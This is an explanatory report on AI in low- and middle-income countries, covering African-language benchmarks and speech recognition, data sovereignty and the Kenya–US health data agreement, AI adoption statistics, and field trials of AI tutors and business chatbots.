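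In its June 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 93.2% on an exam in 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa. An average can hide a low score in one language. If the model scored 94% in 41 of the languages and 60% in Chichewa, the average would still be 93.2%.

Researchers have also paid these languages little attention. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) found 20 to 70 times fewer academic publications from 2020 to 2024 on the ten leading African languages than on the ten leading languages worldwide.

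### Exam questions and everyday language

Translated exams can make a model look worse than it is. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) points out that translation introduces mistakes, and that some of the original questions are about American laws and customs, which are a poor test of whether a model would be useful in Kenya.

Translated multiple-choice tests can also hide weaknesses. Professional translators write complete, correctly spelled sentences, and the model only has to choose an answer. Someone typing on a phone may leave out accents, use slang or switch languages halfway through. In Yoruba, *ọkọ* means husband, *ọkọ̀* a vehicle and *ọkọ́* a hoe, but people often type all three without the marks, so a model has to work out the meaning from the rest of the message.

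The World Bank describes a study of Arabic in which researchers replaced a single key word in a formal sentence with its everyday Egyptian equivalent. One leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%, and another's from 90% to about 55%. The Bank doesn't report how newer models do on this test. Dialects are likely to cause similar trouble in African languages, which have less written text to learn from than Arabic.

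Multiple-choice tests don't show whether a model can write well in a language, which a health chatbot needs to do. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 could sort texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. But translating from English or French into African languages was notably harder for models than the other tasks.

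INCLUDE, another test, avoids translation by using questions from local school and professional exams. Claude Mythos 5 averaged 90.5% on it across 44 languages, which suggests that its high scores don't depend on translated American questions. However, INCLUDE only tests the language used in exams, which can differ from everyday speech.

### Speech

People who can't read need a model that understands speech, and here the gap is much wider. Researchers measure it by the word error rate:

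word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 openly available speech recognition models on 39 African languages. The best were two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta's Omnilingual family, with median error rates of 32% and 34%. The model ranked twelfth had an error rate of 96%. This result makes the field look worse than it is, because 19 of the 52 models were trained only on English. The test also left out commercial services that don't publish their models, some of which may do better.

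If a third of words are wrong and the mistakes fall at random, only about 2% of ten-word questions are transcribed without an error. But many of the mistakes are small. The two best models got only about 10% of characters wrong, so a wrong word may be just one letter off, and a language model can often infer what the caller meant. This is harder when the wrong word is a number or the name of a medicine.

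More accurate speech recognition also takes more computing. On an A100 chip, the most accurate Omnilingual models transcribed five to eight seconds of speech per second. The smallest transcribed 639 seconds of speech per second, but with an error rate of 54%. A busy phone line would need many more chips to run the most accurate models than to run the smallest.

Fine-tuning a model on one language helps but doesn't always solve the problem. *Nufo* (Keli, Sanogo and colleagues, 2026) presents a new collection of 174 hours of speech in Ewe, a language spoken mainly in Ghana and Togo. Whisper, an open speech recognition model from OpenAI, still got 38% of words wrong after fine-tuning on these recordings.

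Real calls are probably harder than these tests. Most of the datasets listed in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) are recordings of people reading sentences aloud. A farmer calling on a cheap phone may hesitate, interrupt himself or have animals making noise in the background. Callers also mix languages, as people in Nairobi do with Swahili and English, but some of the models that Muchai and colleagues tested need the language to be set in advance.

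Switching to English doesn't fully solve the problem. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) cites an earlier audit of speech recognition with speakers born in 171 countries, in which error rates were highest for people from sub-Saharan Africa.

Open speech data is growing. In 2025 the BBC reported that the African Next Voices project had recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. That is about $240 per recorded hour, or $120,000 per language. None of the three countries is low-income. In Rwanda, which is, volunteers have given Mozilla's Common Voice project more than 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda. For Bambara, the most widely spoken language in low-income Mali, *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) provides a test and a public ranking that anyone can submit a model to.

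### What would help, and what it costs

Waiting for better general models costs a poor country nothing, and it has worked very well for Yoruba, but it works less well for languages that no company has a commercial reason to test. Akera and colleagues argue that companies start with the languages that have the most speakers, which leaves patchy coverage within any one country. They think a team that concentrates on one region can cover its languages more efficiently.

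Their own model, Sunflower, supports that view, since its main training run cost less than $2,000 and it scored about twice as high as the original Qwen at translating Ugandan languages. But a short round of fine-tuning is better at changing how a model responds than at teaching it a language. Câmara warns that forcing new facts into a model this way makes it more likely to make things up, though he runs a company that builds its own models and so has an interest in saying this. The World Bank similarly distinguishes fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour, from continued training on a large body of text, which adds knowledge. Sunbird AI used both methods to train Sunflower.

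Another option is to translate the question into English, let the model answer it, and translate the answer back. This lets a small model work in its best language, and developers can add it to almost any service. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) found that Claude 3 Opus beat the leading dedicated translation systems on a quarter of the language pairs tested for translation into English. It also found that a smaller Yoruba–English translator, trained on examples written by Claude, matched or beat Google Translate. Training smaller translators this way makes good translation cheaper to run.

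When a system translates through English, the weak point is translating the answer back, because models write African languages less well than they read them. Mistakes also accumulate across the steps, as they do in voice services. This approach saves few tokens if the same model still has to write the final answer in Amharic.

All these methods need data from people who speak the language. Masakhane, a network of African researchers and volunteers, has organised much of this work since 2019. Its members collected news translations for the 2022 paper *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way*, which showed that fine-tuning on a small, carefully made dataset could greatly improve translation. Volunteers keep the cost down, but they can't be expected to translate for ever. Communities may also want a say in how their work is licensed.

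Building tests in local languages is the cheapest first step. Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues produced about a million words of human-translated test material in eight African languages with more than 160 million speakers. At an assumed 10 cents a word, the translation would have cost about $100,000. A health ministry in Malawi needs far less material. With 500 real questions from patients, in the Chichewa they use, nurses could check whether a cheap model is good enough, whether translating through English improves it, or whether the ministry has to pay for something better.

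## Who controls the data, and what does control cost?

If a health ministry lets nurses send patients' questions to a foreign AI model, people outside the country may be able to read those questions. Data sovereignty is the power of a country or community to decide where its data is stored, who may use it and on what terms. Storing data at home settles only the first of these, because a foreign government may still have legal power over the company that runs the servers, and someone else may make money from the data. A low-income country can get good legal control fairly cheaply by running a small model on its own machine, but it can't do this with the strongest models because their developers don't release the weights.

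### How foreign law reaches a local server

Governments claim authority over what happens on their territory and over their own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* explains that these claims can overlap, so an American company with a data centre in Nairobi may have to obey both Kenyan and American law.

The US Cloud Act lets American investigators obtain data that American companies hold abroad, but they generally need a judge's warrant in a criminal case to read the contents of files or messages. The company can object that handing over the data would break another country's law, but the Act sets out a procedure for this only if that country has a special agreement with the United States. No low-income country has such an agreement, though Britain and Australia do.

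TechCentral's *US pushes back as the world tries to keep data out* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has told American diplomats to push back against foreign concerns about the law. According to EconoTimes, his memo of 23 November gave them until 19 December to raise the matter with other governments.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far the law applies abroad, and Chinese officials deny that they ask companies to break other countries' laws. But a Chinese company that wanted to refuse would have no independent court to turn to. This matters in Africa because Chinese companies run data centres in countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal.

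A customer can limit what either government can obtain by encrypting its files and keeping the key, so that the company can hand over only scrambled data. This works for stored records, but a model normally can't answer a question while it is encrypted. For AI, it matters more whether the company keeps a copy of the question afterwards.

### What may leave Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria

Localisation laws require some data to stay in the country. The table summarises the main rules in Rwanda, a low-income country, and in Kenya and Nigeria, which are lower-middle-income. The summary of Kenya's rules follows *Kenya’s Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026).

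| Country | What must stay | What may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda (2021 law) | Personal data, unless the regulator has certified the organisation to store it abroad | Data with the regulator's authorisation, the person's consent or another listed ground, such as a contract |
| Kenya (2019 and 2023 laws) | Health data | Health data only in prescribed cases, such as treatment abroad; other personal data with adequate safeguards |
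| Nigeria (2023 law) | No general rule, though separate guidelines cover government data | Personal data, if the recipient's laws or contract protect it adequately, or on grounds such as consent |

None of these laws stops a nurse from asking a foreign chatbot how much malaria medicine to give a 12-kilogram child, because the question identifies nobody. If she added the child's name and village, a Rwandan clinic would need one of the listed grounds to send the question, and a Kenyan clinic might not be allowed to send it at all.

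The African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework is non-binding. It encourages African countries to let data move between them under common safeguards, and recommends that governments weigh the costs before requiring local storage. That would suit small countries, which could then share a data centre. Kenya's health law hinders such sharing because it would keep Kenyan records off a cheaper server in Ethiopia.

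Kenya has shown that it can enforce its rules against a company that operates there. Worldcoin, a project linked to OpenAI's Sam Altman, collected biometric data from about 300,000 Kenyans, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete all of it. Such an order would be much harder to enforce against a foreign government.

### A health ministry's choices

Suppose a ministry expects 20,000 questions a day from nurses, and each takes 1,000 tokens to read and 500 to answer. The ministry could use a foreign API, rent chips in a foreign company's local data centre, or buy its own server. The table compares a large model, which needs eight H100 chips, with a small one that fits on a single chip.

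| | Foreign API | Foreign company's local cloud | Ministry's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, per year | $51,000 | $950,000 | $66,000 plus staff |
| Small model, per year | $3,300 | $119,000 | $8,300 plus staff |
| Choice of models | Almost any | Open-weight models, and others if the company offers them there | Open-weight models only |
| Likeliest causes of failure | A broken internet link, or a supplier that withdraws | A local network fault, or a supplier that withdraws | Power cuts and broken parts |
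| Foreign governments that could demand data | The company's, and that of the country where the computers are | The company's | None directly |

The large model's API price is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the small model's is the 2024 price of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The cloud figures assume chips rented day and night at the African price of $13.55 per chip-hour. A customer big enough to pay $2 per chip-hour would spend only $140,000 for the large model or $18,000 for the small one. The last column spreads the price of $30,000 chips over five years and adds electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, with each chip drawing 1.3 kilowatts day and night. It excludes the rest of the machine, the building and a spare server, which could easily double the total.

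So control is expensive for the large model and quite cheap for the small one. A ministry that already employs good technicians could run the small model for perhaps $17,000 a year, not counting their pay. It would make more mistakes than the best models, though fine-tuning on local questions would help. If the ministry had only one technician and that person quit, the service might stop the next time something broke.

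An API spares the ministry that work, but the supplier or its government could cut off access. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reports that American diplomats have had to answer foreign talk of a "kill switch" after the Trump administration tried to control AI companies' models.

A ministry could reasonably use more than one of these options. It could send general medical questions to the best cheap API and keep anything about a particular patient on its own small server. Software can remove names before a question is sent, but a mention of a 34-year-old mother of triplets in a small village would still identify her.

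### Kenya's sovereign clouds

Kenya now has another option in Servernah Cloud, a local cloud that three local technology firms launched and run for customers with sensitive data (Njaaga, 2026). Atlancis supplies the cloud platform, EverseTech the AI services and iXAfrica the data centre, a 22.5-megawatt site in Nairobi (TechAfrica News, 2026).

In May 2026 iXAfrica and another partner launched Baobab, which AlgeriaTech also calls Kenya's first sovereign public cloud. Baobab bills in shillings, which protects customers from exchange-rate swings, and charges nothing for moving data out, which makes it easier to leave. It guarantees 99.9% uptime, which allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year.

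iXAfrica will also host a cloud region for Oracle, an American company, which was still preparing it in mid-November, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government*. A hospital could then choose between Servernah and Oracle in data centres with the same landlord. Its records would sit in Nairobi either way, but the Cloud Act would plainly cover only Oracle.

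A data centre's ownership can also change. The American company Digital Realty bought the Kenyan data centre firm iColo and now runs its new Nairobi site (allAfrica, *East Africa*, 2026). A data centre company that only rents out space and power has less access to customers' data than a cloud company, but a ministry should still check who owns each.

### The fight over Kenya's health data

In December 2025 Kenya signed a five-year health agreement with the United States, the first under the Trump administration's "America First" health strategy. The US promised $1.6 billion, mostly to fight diseases such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and Kenya promised $850 million. A separate agreement, which People Daily quotes, gave the US government data from Kenyan health programmes for seven years.

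*Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2026) lists the agreement's safeguards. Kenya would supply mainly totals and withhold individual records "to the maximum extent practical". The United States could use the data only for the agreed purposes, Kenya would remain its sole owner, and Kenyan law would prevail in a disagreement.

Their main objection is that Kenya would own the data without controlling it, because it had no clear way to check what happened to it. Munga and Mosero go further, saying the agreement contained no binding limits on reuse, which seems to conflict with the clause about agreed purposes. Either way, the practical worry is the same, because limits would give Kenya little protection if nobody could check that they were followed.

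Totals can also identify people. If a table shows one HIV patient over 80 at a village clinic, the neighbours may know who it is. JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) criticises the agreement for ignoring AI's ability to identify people in anonymised data. It adds that AI can retain what it has extracted, so a user may still have the information they need after the original records are deleted.

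Campaigners went to court within days, and the High Court suspended the whole agreement on 19 December 2025. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026. Capital FM reported in October that the judges did so because they feared patients would lose treatment and some would die. The government said the programmes served about 1.4 million Kenyans.

On 8 December 2026, Kenya's High Court struck down both the health agreement and the data-sharing agreement with immediate effect. It refused the government's request for a 30-day delay, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026).

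Early reports differ on the grounds for the ruling. The New Statesman's *Court declares Kenya US health funding deal unconstitutional* (2026) says the government failed to meet constitutional requirements on medical privacy. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) says the process lacked public participation, transparency and accountability. KELIN is a Kenyan legal charity that Maleche directs, so it had strong reason to emphasize any finding on privacy. If its account is right, the government could consult the public and then sign much the same data clauses again.

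The judgment also can't bring back any data that Kenya shared between May and December. According to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026), one of the groups that sued had warned that Kenyan courts would have no power to recall data once it had left the country.

### Who can afford to refuse?

By September 2026, 35 countries had signed health agreements under the same strategy. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* that Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia refused, mainly because of American demands for health data. You, Gao and Xu (2026), who work for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, report in *World Insights* that the proposed agreement would have given ten American bodies access to Ghanaian data without prior approval, and that Ghana's data regulator called it "outsourcing the health data architecture of the country". Xinhua has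 an interest in embarrassing Washington, but the regulator's objections are specific.

None of the three countries that refused is low-income. Two low-income countries, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, signed, though Congolese campaigners have also gone to court. Three refusals are too few to prove much, but a government that relies on aid to pay for HIV drugs has little room to bargain over data.

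The United States also wants samples of viruses and other pathogens, which companies can use to develop vaccines. Its template asked for 25 years of sharing, according to Devex, and Kenya said it had not signed that part. Emily Bass, who published the template in *Full Text of America First Global Health Strategy Specimen Sharing Agreement*, found no firm promise that countries supplying samples would get the resulting tests, treatments or vaccines. The United States rejects a system proposed by the World Health Organization in which those countries would share the benefits.

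The charge of data extraction is strongest when a country hands over scarce data, a company may profit from it, and the country has no guaranteed share of the profit. In this respect the country is worse off than Kenya was with M-Pesa, because Kenya could tax M-Pesa but can't tax a foreign company's profits from a copy of its data.

Local hosting does not keep all the profits at home either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted "sovereign AI" since 2023, and Dale (2025) points out in *Sovereign AI in 2025* that countries that adopt the idea will mostly be buying Nvidia chips.

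### Licences that charge richer users

Some African researchers want to share language data without giving it away to large companies. Chijioke Okorie and colleagues at the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License. Users in Africa and other developing countries may use the data free if they credit its makers and share what they build from it on the same terms. Users in richer countries must first agree to give something back, such as money, training or equipment. Lelapa AI's Esethu licence is similar, and its fees are meant to pay for collecting more data.

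Such licences are hard to enforce. Copyright protects a recording or a translation, but not the facts about a language that a model learns from it. In 2025 two American judges ruled that AI companies' training on copyrighted books was fair use in the cases before them, so an American company might not need a licence. A contract binds only the people who accept it, so it may not bind a company that gets the files from someone else. Few companies publish what they train on, so a community in Mali may never find out that a model was trained on its recordings. An American company might also claim the free terms through an office in Nairobi.

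Communities can protect themselves better by controlling access, for example by releasing a sample and giving the full dataset only to users who sign a contract. A large company with a reputation to protect may well prefer to sign.

But the fees are unlikely to be large. African Next Voices spent about $120,000 per language on its recordings. If a community asked for much more than that, a company could pay other speakers to make new recordings instead. Even a $50,000 fee would pay for about 200 more hours of speech.

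### When strict rules backfire

Requiring local servers costs small countries the most per user, because a server costs much the same however few people use it. At 1,000 questions a day, the ministry's own large model would cost about 18 cents per answer, compared with 0.7 cents through the API. A foreign company might build a data centre in India to keep its customers there, but it would probably stop serving Burundi rather than build one.

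Strict rules can also keep a country's people out of training data. Models already have little Chichewa to learn from, and a law that kept Malawian radio recordings in the country would leave them with even less. Medical AI trained only on data from patients in rich countries may give bad advice in Malawi.

These arguments apply to different kinds of data, though. Speech recognition can improve without exporting anyone's HIV records, and restricting the export of old newspapers does little to protect patients' privacy. A low-income country could therefore keep identifiable medical records under its own control and allow most language data to be exported, under a licence if the people who made it want one. Medical data is harder to share for training because it is both useful and private. A hospital could let outside researchers train a model on its own server and take away only the weights,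 after checking that the model doesn't reproduce patients' records.

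## How many people and firms in poorer countries use AI so far?

AI reached many poorer countries within months of reaching rich ones, but very few people in low-income countries use it. In April 2025, about one person in 500 there used ChatGPT, compared with more than one in five in high-income countries. Firms in some middle-income countries have adopted chatbots quickly, but they are further behind American firms in using AI to automate work.

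### How soon and how much

A technology can arrive in a country early and still be rare there decades later. Economists therefore measure both the lag, which is how many years after the leaders a country first gets the technology, and the intensity of use, which is how much of it the country uses for its size once it has arrived.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri compared how late countries adopted 25 technologies over two centuries and how intensively they used them. They found that the adoption lag between rich and poor countries shrank, while the difference in intensity of use grew. The World Bank puts the lag at about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet.

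ChatGPT spread beyond high-income countries faster than the internet did. According to the World Bank, the internet took six years to reach 3% of people in high-income countries and 12 years elsewhere. ChatGPT took one month in high-income countries and six months elsewhere. But the six-month figure reflects middle-income countries, because ChatGPT had reached only about 0.2% of people in low-income countries more than two years after its launch.

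Rapid early adoption in middle-income countries also slowed. Their share of ChatGPT's traffic reached half within six months of its launch but had fallen to a little over 40% by April 2025, according to the World Bank.

### One person in 500

The best figures by income group come from *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), which uses estimates of visits to the 60 most popular AI websites. In April 2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries.

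These percentages cover only internet users, who make up 93% of people in high-income countries and 27% in low-income countries. As a share of the whole population, ChatGPT's users made up about 22% in high-income countries and 0.19% in low-income countries. That gap is nearly 120-fold, compared with about 34-fold among internet users.

Most of the gap between high-income and low-income countries comes from how many people use AI rather than how often each user does. In May 2025, the average internet user in a high-income country visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as one in a low-income country, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Since ChatGPT users were about 34 times as common in high-income countries, each made only about one and a half times as many visits as a user in a low-income country.

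Liu and colleagues also followed users over the year to April 2025. Visits per user rose by 56% in high-income countries and 42% in low-income ones, and the average visit grew longer by 133% and 162% respectively. So the time each user spent grew about 3.6-fold in high-income countries and 3.7-fold in low-income ones, but only 2.7-fold in lower-middle-income countries. The few people in low-income countries who use ChatGPT are therefore keeping up with users elsewhere, but they are probably an unusual group, with good phones and reliable connections.

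### What the counts miss

Website traffic figures leave out AI use through other apps. The Sierra Leonean teachers' queries, for example, went through WhatsApp, so none would have counted as a visit to ChatGPT. Meta has offered its own assistant inside WhatsApp in Malawi and Uganda, both low-income countries, since April 2024.

Counting devices also distorts the comparison. Someone in Paris with a laptop and a phone may count as two users, while a family in Niger that shares one phone counts as one. People who use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, are counted in the wrong country. Some need a VPN because AI companies don't serve their country.

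Most of these errors make the gap look larger than it is, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it. Even if the figures left out four out of five users in low-income countries, the true share of internet users there who use AI would be 3.5%, about a seventh of the share in rich countries.

Microsoft tries to estimate use of all generative AI tools, not just ChatGPT, by taking data from its own products and adjusting for the devices people use and how many people are online. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used such a tool in early 2026. The figure was 27.5% in the "Global North" and 15.4% in the "Global South", according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. Most people in the second group live in middle-income countries, so the average is a poor guide to low-income ones.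 An earlier edition, the *AI Diffusion Report*, put some of the least developed countries below 10%. The estimates are probably least reliable in those countries, because most people there go online with Android phones and Microsoft has less data and must infer more.

Estimates of AI use can differ widely. The research company GWI found that 97.5% of Kenyan internet users had used AI in the past month, the highest share in 54 markets, compared with 71.5% in the United States, according to Maputo Fast Forward's *Kenya tops global ranking for Artificial Intelligence use*. GWI's figure for South Africa was 89.9%, as Capital FM's *Kenya ranks first globally on AI usage* reports, while Microsoft estimates that 23.1% of working-age South Africans use AI, according to IT-Online. Most South Africans are online, so GWI's exclusion of people who are offline can't explain the whole gap. People who answer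 online surveys are presumably also keener internet users than other people.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish data on their own customers. OpenAI's data cover individual accounts but not those that employers and schools manage, according to its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). The data also leave out people under 18, who make up roughly half the population in many low-income countries. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a result above 1 means the country uses Claude more than its working-age population would suggest. The sample for Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covers just one week in February, so a holiday or a network failure could noticeably change a small country's result.

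| Measure | What it counts | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits | Visitors to 60 AI sites | AI inside other apps, use through APIs, much of China |
| Microsoft's estimate | Working-age people who use any generative AI tool | Devices without Microsoft software, except by adjustment |
| ChatGPT accounts | Messages from individual accounts | Under-18s, school and company accounts, countries without service |
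| Claude index | Claude use relative to working-age population | People who use other models |
| Online surveys | Internet users who say they used AI recently | Everyone offline, and probably many light internet users |

### Firms with five workers or more

In 2026, the World Bank surveyed 4,205 firms in India, Nigeria, Mexico, the United States, Kenya, Thailand and Jordan. Fewer than 5% of firms in Kenya and Nigeria had used any AI by 2022, but about 40% had by 2025, the same share as in the United States. The sample included 777 firms in Nigeria, 392 in the United States and only 360 in Kenya, so the true Kenyan figure could easily be five percentage points higher or lower.

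The 40% figure counts a firm from the year it first used any AI, so it shows how fast firms started using AI. The gap is larger in how firms use it. The next table gives the share of firms that use chatbots and the share that use AI agents or automate a process with AI.

| Firms | United States | Average of the six other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 5–19 workers, chatbot | 24% | 17% |
| 5–19 workers, agents or automation | 14% | 8% |
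| 20 or more workers, chatbot | 51% | 27% |
| 20 or more workers, agents or automation | 42% | 14% |

The American lead in AI use is widest among larger firms, even though such firms usually have the money and staff to adopt a technology first. Larger American firms are about twice as likely as their counterparts abroad to use a chatbot and three times as likely to use agents or automation.

Firms need little preparation to use a chatbot. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their records mostly by hand use some form of AI, usually a chatbot on a phone. But a firm that wants an agent to process its invoices needs to have them on a computer. Firms with better-than-average management practices were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI, though this may be because good managers are quicker to try anything new.

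The survey left out low-income countries and covered only formal manufacturing, construction and service firms with at least five workers. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed, and many of the rest work on farms or in smaller businesses. The figures therefore describe a minority of workers even in Kenya and Nigeria.

In another survey, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for private business, polled more than 2,200 companies in over 85 countries in June 2025. About 40% used AI, according to the World Bank's *How AI travels*. But all the companies surveyed had backing from the IFC or from investment funds it supports, so they were not typical. African Business' *AI Begins to Take Root in Emerging Market Firms* (2026) reports that even in this group, 64% of digital firms used AI but only 16% of traditional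 ones did.

Estimates also depend heavily on how surveys define AI use. In 2025 the World Bank put "intentional" AI adoption by firms at 8% in advanced economies, far below what its 2026 survey found in the United States. Some of the difference is growth, but a firm whose manager occasionally asks a chatbot to improve an email may count as an adopter in one survey and not in another.

### Who the users are

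Within poorer countries, people with computer skills are the first to use AI. In a February 2026 article, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber of the World Bank compared use by occupation in middle-income countries and found that information technology workers led. Other data showed that more than half of teachers in many of these countries already used AI. The article left out low-income countries because it had too few observations from them.

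Claude's users in India fit this pattern. Anthropic's *Economic Index* found that more than half of their use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. Claude is popular with programmers everywhere, so this overstates how technical AI users are in general. ChatGPT has a broader following in India. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* reports that it has more student users there than in any other country and 100 million weekly users overall, which is still only about 7% of Indians.

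Women now send more than half of ChatGPT's messages worldwide, judging by users' first names. But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola and two low-income countries, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali, as the countries where use skews most towards men. Guessing sex from names is imprecise, and OpenAI drops countries where it can't classify at least half of users. Still, the list is plausible, because women in these countries are less likely than men to own a phone or be able to read.

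There is much less evidence on how AI use differs between cities and villages. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* found a significant gap in AI use between urban and rural counties. The gap is probably far wider in low-income countries, since Africans in cities are more than twice as likely to be online as those in the countryside, according to the International Telecommunication Union.

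### Is income the whole explanation?

Richer countries use more AI. Anthropic found that where output per person is 1% higher, Claude use per working-age person is about 0.7% higher. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per working-age person.

But income is a poor guide to differences among middle-income countries. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) split the countries in Anthropic's data into three income groups and found that the relationship between income and AI use largely disappeared in the middle group. Some weakening is inevitable, because countries in the same group have similar incomes and other differences matter more. He also objected to including the Seychelles, where Claude use looked implausibly high, probably because of VPNs.

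Earlier research by Liu and Wang found that India, the Philippines, Brazil and Mexico used AI more than their incomes would predict. Good internet infrastructure, a large service sector and knowledge of English were all associated with higher use. Microsoft found that people in Malawi and Laos used AI less than their income and internet access would suggest, and pointed to the shortage of digital text in their languages. That may well be part of the reason, though Malawi also has little electricity and expensive internet data.

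The kind of work people do explains some of the gap, since a farm labourer has fewer tasks for a chatbot than an accountant does. But the World Bank calculates that jobs in high-income countries are only about three times as suited to AI as jobs in low-income countries, while internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT (a figure based on rounding their share up to 25%). Differences in skills probably explain much of the rest. According to the World Bank, 66% of people in high-income countries have basic digital skills, while very few people in low-income countries do.

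### Is the gap closing?

Microsoft and OpenAI give opposite answers on whether poorer countries are catching up in AI use. Microsoft estimates that between late 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose from 24.7% to 27.5% in the Global North and from 14.1% to 15.4% in the Global South. The gap grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points, and use also grew slightly faster in the North in relative terms.

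Countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania rose in OpenAI's ranking of messages per person in the second quarter of 2026. The company's *From asking to doing* (2026) concludes from this that the gap is closing, but a country can rise in a ranking while falling further behind the leader. The three countries that rose most were Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, none of which is low-income.

OpenAI also found that the number of ChatGPT users had grown proportionally fastest in the least developed countries since July 2023. Fast proportional growth is easier when there are few users to start with. If use rises from 0.1% to 1% of people in one country and from 10% to 25% in another, it has grown tenfold in the first, but the gap between them has widened by about 14 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that low-income countries accounted for only 0.3% of new ChatGPT users in the year to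 April 2025.

The percentage-point gap between rich and poor countries usually widens while rich countries are adopting a technology quickly, then narrows once nearly everyone there has it. Mobile phones followed this pattern, and chatbots might too, but people in the leading countries are also moving on to more demanding uses. Among more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading countries used three times as much of the models' reasoning per person as the lagging ones, according to OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang*. Few low-income countries are likely to have enough users to be in that group.

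## What happened when AI was tried in poorer countries?

In trials in poorer countries, AI tutors raised test scores, and software that reads medical images helped some patients get treatment sooner. People generally liked using chatbots that advise business owners and health workers, but on average the chatbots made no clear difference to profits or to patients' health. Most of the trials took place in lower-middle-income countries, so there is little direct evidence for low-income ones.

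### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, a lower-middle-income country. A randomly chosen group could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, while the rest got an ordinary business guide. Otis and colleagues could not detect an average effect on revenue and profits over the five months.

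The average combined two opposite results. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15% from the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. According to Otis and colleagues, both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. For example, a struggling shopkeeper who is given five ideas might pick the easiest, cutting her prices, and earn less because she doesn't sell much more.

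The explanation is less certain than the result. The paper's first version attributed the weaker owners' losses to the harder problems they asked about. But either explanation weakens the hope that AI can substitute for scarce expertise, because the people who most need advice may be the least able to judge it.

### Tutors in Ghana and Nigeria

Unlike the study of Sierra Leone's teachers, trials in Ghana and Nigeria, both lower-middle-income countries, tested pupils. In Ghana, Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) studied about 1,000 pupils at 11 schools. Some used Rori, the mathematics tutor that works by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week on top of their normal lessons. After about eight months, they had gained 0.36 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 64% of the comparison group. Rori costs about $5 per pupil.

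The World Bank ran a trial in Nigeria, where secondary pupils practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then based on GPT-4. Teachers supervised the sessions, which ran twice a week for six weeks and cost roughly $50 per pupil. Pupils in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than pupils outside it on a test written for the trial, but part of that test covered AI and computer skills, which the programme had taught. On their school's ordinary end-of-term exam, they scored 0.21 standard deviations higher.

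Education researchers often convert such gains into years of schooling. The World Bank uses the rule

years of schooling = gain in standard deviations × 4.7

The Nigerian exam result is therefore worth about one year of schooling, and the result on the programme's own test about a year and a half. These gains seem very large for six weeks, partly because pupils in poorer countries learn so little in ordinary lessons. The rule implies that they normally gain only about 0.21 standard deviations in a whole year.

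In both trials, the pupils who used AI also got extra teaching time, so the trials can't show whether the chatbot taught better than a workbook or a human tutor would have in the same hours. The chatbot was probably cheaper than a human tutor.

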